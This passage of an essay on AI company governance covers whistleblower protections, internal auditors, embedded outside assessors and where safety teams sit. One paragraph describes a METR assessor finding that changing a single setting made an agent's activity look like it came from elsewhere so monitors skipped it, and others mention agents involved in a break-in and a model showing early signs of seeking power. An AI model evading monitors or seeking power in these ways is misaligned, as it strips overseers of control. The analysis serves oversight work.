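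Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. In the version it adopted in October 2024, Anthropic committed to letting staff anonymously report suspected breaches to the executive responsible for the policy. It also promised to protect people who report from retaliation, and to provide a way to take complaints about that executive to the board.

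This is a sensible way to catch rule-breaking, but a company can follow its rules and still do something dangerous. Coxon feared what competition would make companies do later, so he had no breach to report. Leike's disagreement with OpenAI's priorities wouldn't have fitted such a process either. The NRC's differing professional opinions, by contrast, are for people who think the agency is wrong, and allegations of misconduct go elsewhere.

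California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, turned some of these promises into law. Large AI developers must give certain employees a way to report anonymously when they believe in good faith that the company is breaking the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must tell the employee each month what it is doing about the report, and pass reports and responses to its officers and directors at least every quarter.

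The law also bans retaliation against these employees for taking such information to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and bans contracts that would stop them. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Shifting the burden of proof in this way is valuable because whistleblowers usually find a manager's motive hard to prove.

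The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. Coxon worked on pre-training, so he might well have fallen outside it. The law's list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or the public, so open letters and resignation threads aren't covered. The company has to give updates, but these provisions don't require it to use an independent reviewer, pause its work or publish an answer, so outsiders may never learn that anyone complained.

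### Auditors and outside assessors

Directors depend heavily on what executives tell them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI companies do what most listed companies already do and employ auditors who report directly to the board. These auditors check how the company manages its risks, not only its accounts. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a model is low-risk, and the head of audit might tell it that the method behind that rating is flawed. In terms of the boiler company, the auditor estimates how often the managers would give the same reassurance about a flawed boiler.

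Staff could also take concerns to auditors. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power. A research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire her. She could go to the auditors, who could take the matter to the board without sensitive details leaving the company.

He acknowledges that audits can delay launches, that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger financial results, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Auditors might have given OpenAI's board another source of information in 2023, when directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them, but it is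 hard to say whether that would have prevented the board crisis.

Outside assessors are harder for managers to capture, though they usually see less. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes placing them inside AI companies, with much the same access as the companies' own risk staff. Other industries already have similar arrangements. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

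In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. One was that changing a single software setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere else, so that the monitors skipped it. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. A manager could sincerely assure people that the monitoring worked while being unaware of a fault like this.

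That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned, investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI did let them come back for more information, which is more access than outsiders usually get.

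The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's has promised continuing access. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the assessors would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board, and the company would have to publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Together, these steps would give outsiders something close to the NRC's written answer.

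The terms of the contract affect how much outsiders can learn from a clean report. Charnock and colleagues note that the contract could even let a company withdraw before the assessors publish. Suppose 20% of companies have a serious weakness, and assessors find it 80% of the time and never report one that isn't there. A clean report then lowers the chance that a company has a weakness, as an outsider would estimate it, from 20% to about 5%. But if a company can quietly drop an assessor who finds something and hire a second, a clean report lowers it only to about 8%. Companies could fix this by announcing each assessment when it begins, since a missing report would then be a warning.

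Assessors might also hear from employees who have told their managers nothing. This would be valuable, though some employees will say less when an outsider is present. For now the arrangement is voluntary, and a company that invites assessors in risks bad publicity that its more secretive competitors avoid. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they are following the state's rules, which is a narrower job than looking for problems of any kind.

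### Should safety have its own team?

All these procedures depend on somebody in the organisation who looks for danger and can object when they find it. Ball and his critics disagreed about where those people should work.

Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that a separate safety team tends to become an internal police force. Product engineers and managers start to see the team as an opponent and discount its warnings, even when the warnings are right. The team also has too much to watch, so it may miss whole categories of risk or concentrate on whether people are following the rules. He thought this had happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, though he accepted that both had other causes.

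Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, warns that growing safety bureaucracies turn an ethical responsibility of the people doing the work into "a bureaucratic accountability to non-operational people". If a safety department mainly counts completed forms, its approval is weak evidence of safety.

One commenter objected that the Superalignment team was a research project, not a watchdog. The commenter compared it to Anthropic's team that studies how models work inside, and said OpenAI had other people to police its products. Ball had partly anticipated this, admitting that Dekker's distinction fitted a research team imperfectly. The objection is a good one, because a company that closes a research team loses research, whether or not the team got on with its colleagues.

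The main argument for a separate safety team is that it would have more power. A safety researcher who reports to the person responsible for the launch can give excellent advice but will find it hard to insist on a delay. If every team is responsible for safety, there may also be nobody whose job is to say no.

The Columbia investigation supports this reply more than it supports Ball, who cited both shuttle disasters as cases where managers ignored a separate safety team. Most of the people who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing were engineers, not safety staff, and the board found that the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. But the board wanted safety staff and technical decisions to be more independent of the programme, and did not conclude that NASA should merge the safety staff into it.

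The board's plan allows for Dekker's worry. The board wanted to give authority over technical requirements to engineers who understood them, not to create another office to collect forms. An organisation can spread safety work through every team and still keep the power to refuse a launch separate. Ball wrote that "some centralized safety oversight is essential", so he and his critics may disagree less about the need for central oversight than about whether OpenAI had kept enough of it.

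OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026 are a partial test of that question. The Next Web reported that Mia Glaese took over OpenAI's safety teams in July, becoming vice-president of both research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen argued that safety staff would now shape decisions earlier, which is a good reason to put them close to researchers. But it doesn't answer the complaint that the same executive is now responsible for research and for the people who might want to delay it. NASA has technical authorities to avoid that arrangement.

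In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied it. In a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report, and TNW conceded it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

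The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity. People who work in different groups but share a boss can be called a team or a former team, so the label tells an outsider very little. OpenAI's denial is still more useful than a bare reassurance, because the company named the person who is supposed to keep track of all these areas. It didn't say whether she can stop a launch or who could overrule her.

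Two decisions since July suggest that someone at OpenAI can say no on safety grounds, even after safety work was spread around the company. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company itself called critical. In September, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns.

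They are only modest evidence that the new structure works, though. Both came within about two months of the Hugging Face break-in, when almost any company would have been nervous, and OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may also have made their former colleagues less willing to object. A refusal with no recent scandal and a competitor about to launch would be stronger evidence.

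OpenAI could clear up much of the doubt without reorganising its teams. It could say who can stop a launch and who can overrule that person, and publish how often that person has been overruled and the reasons given each time.
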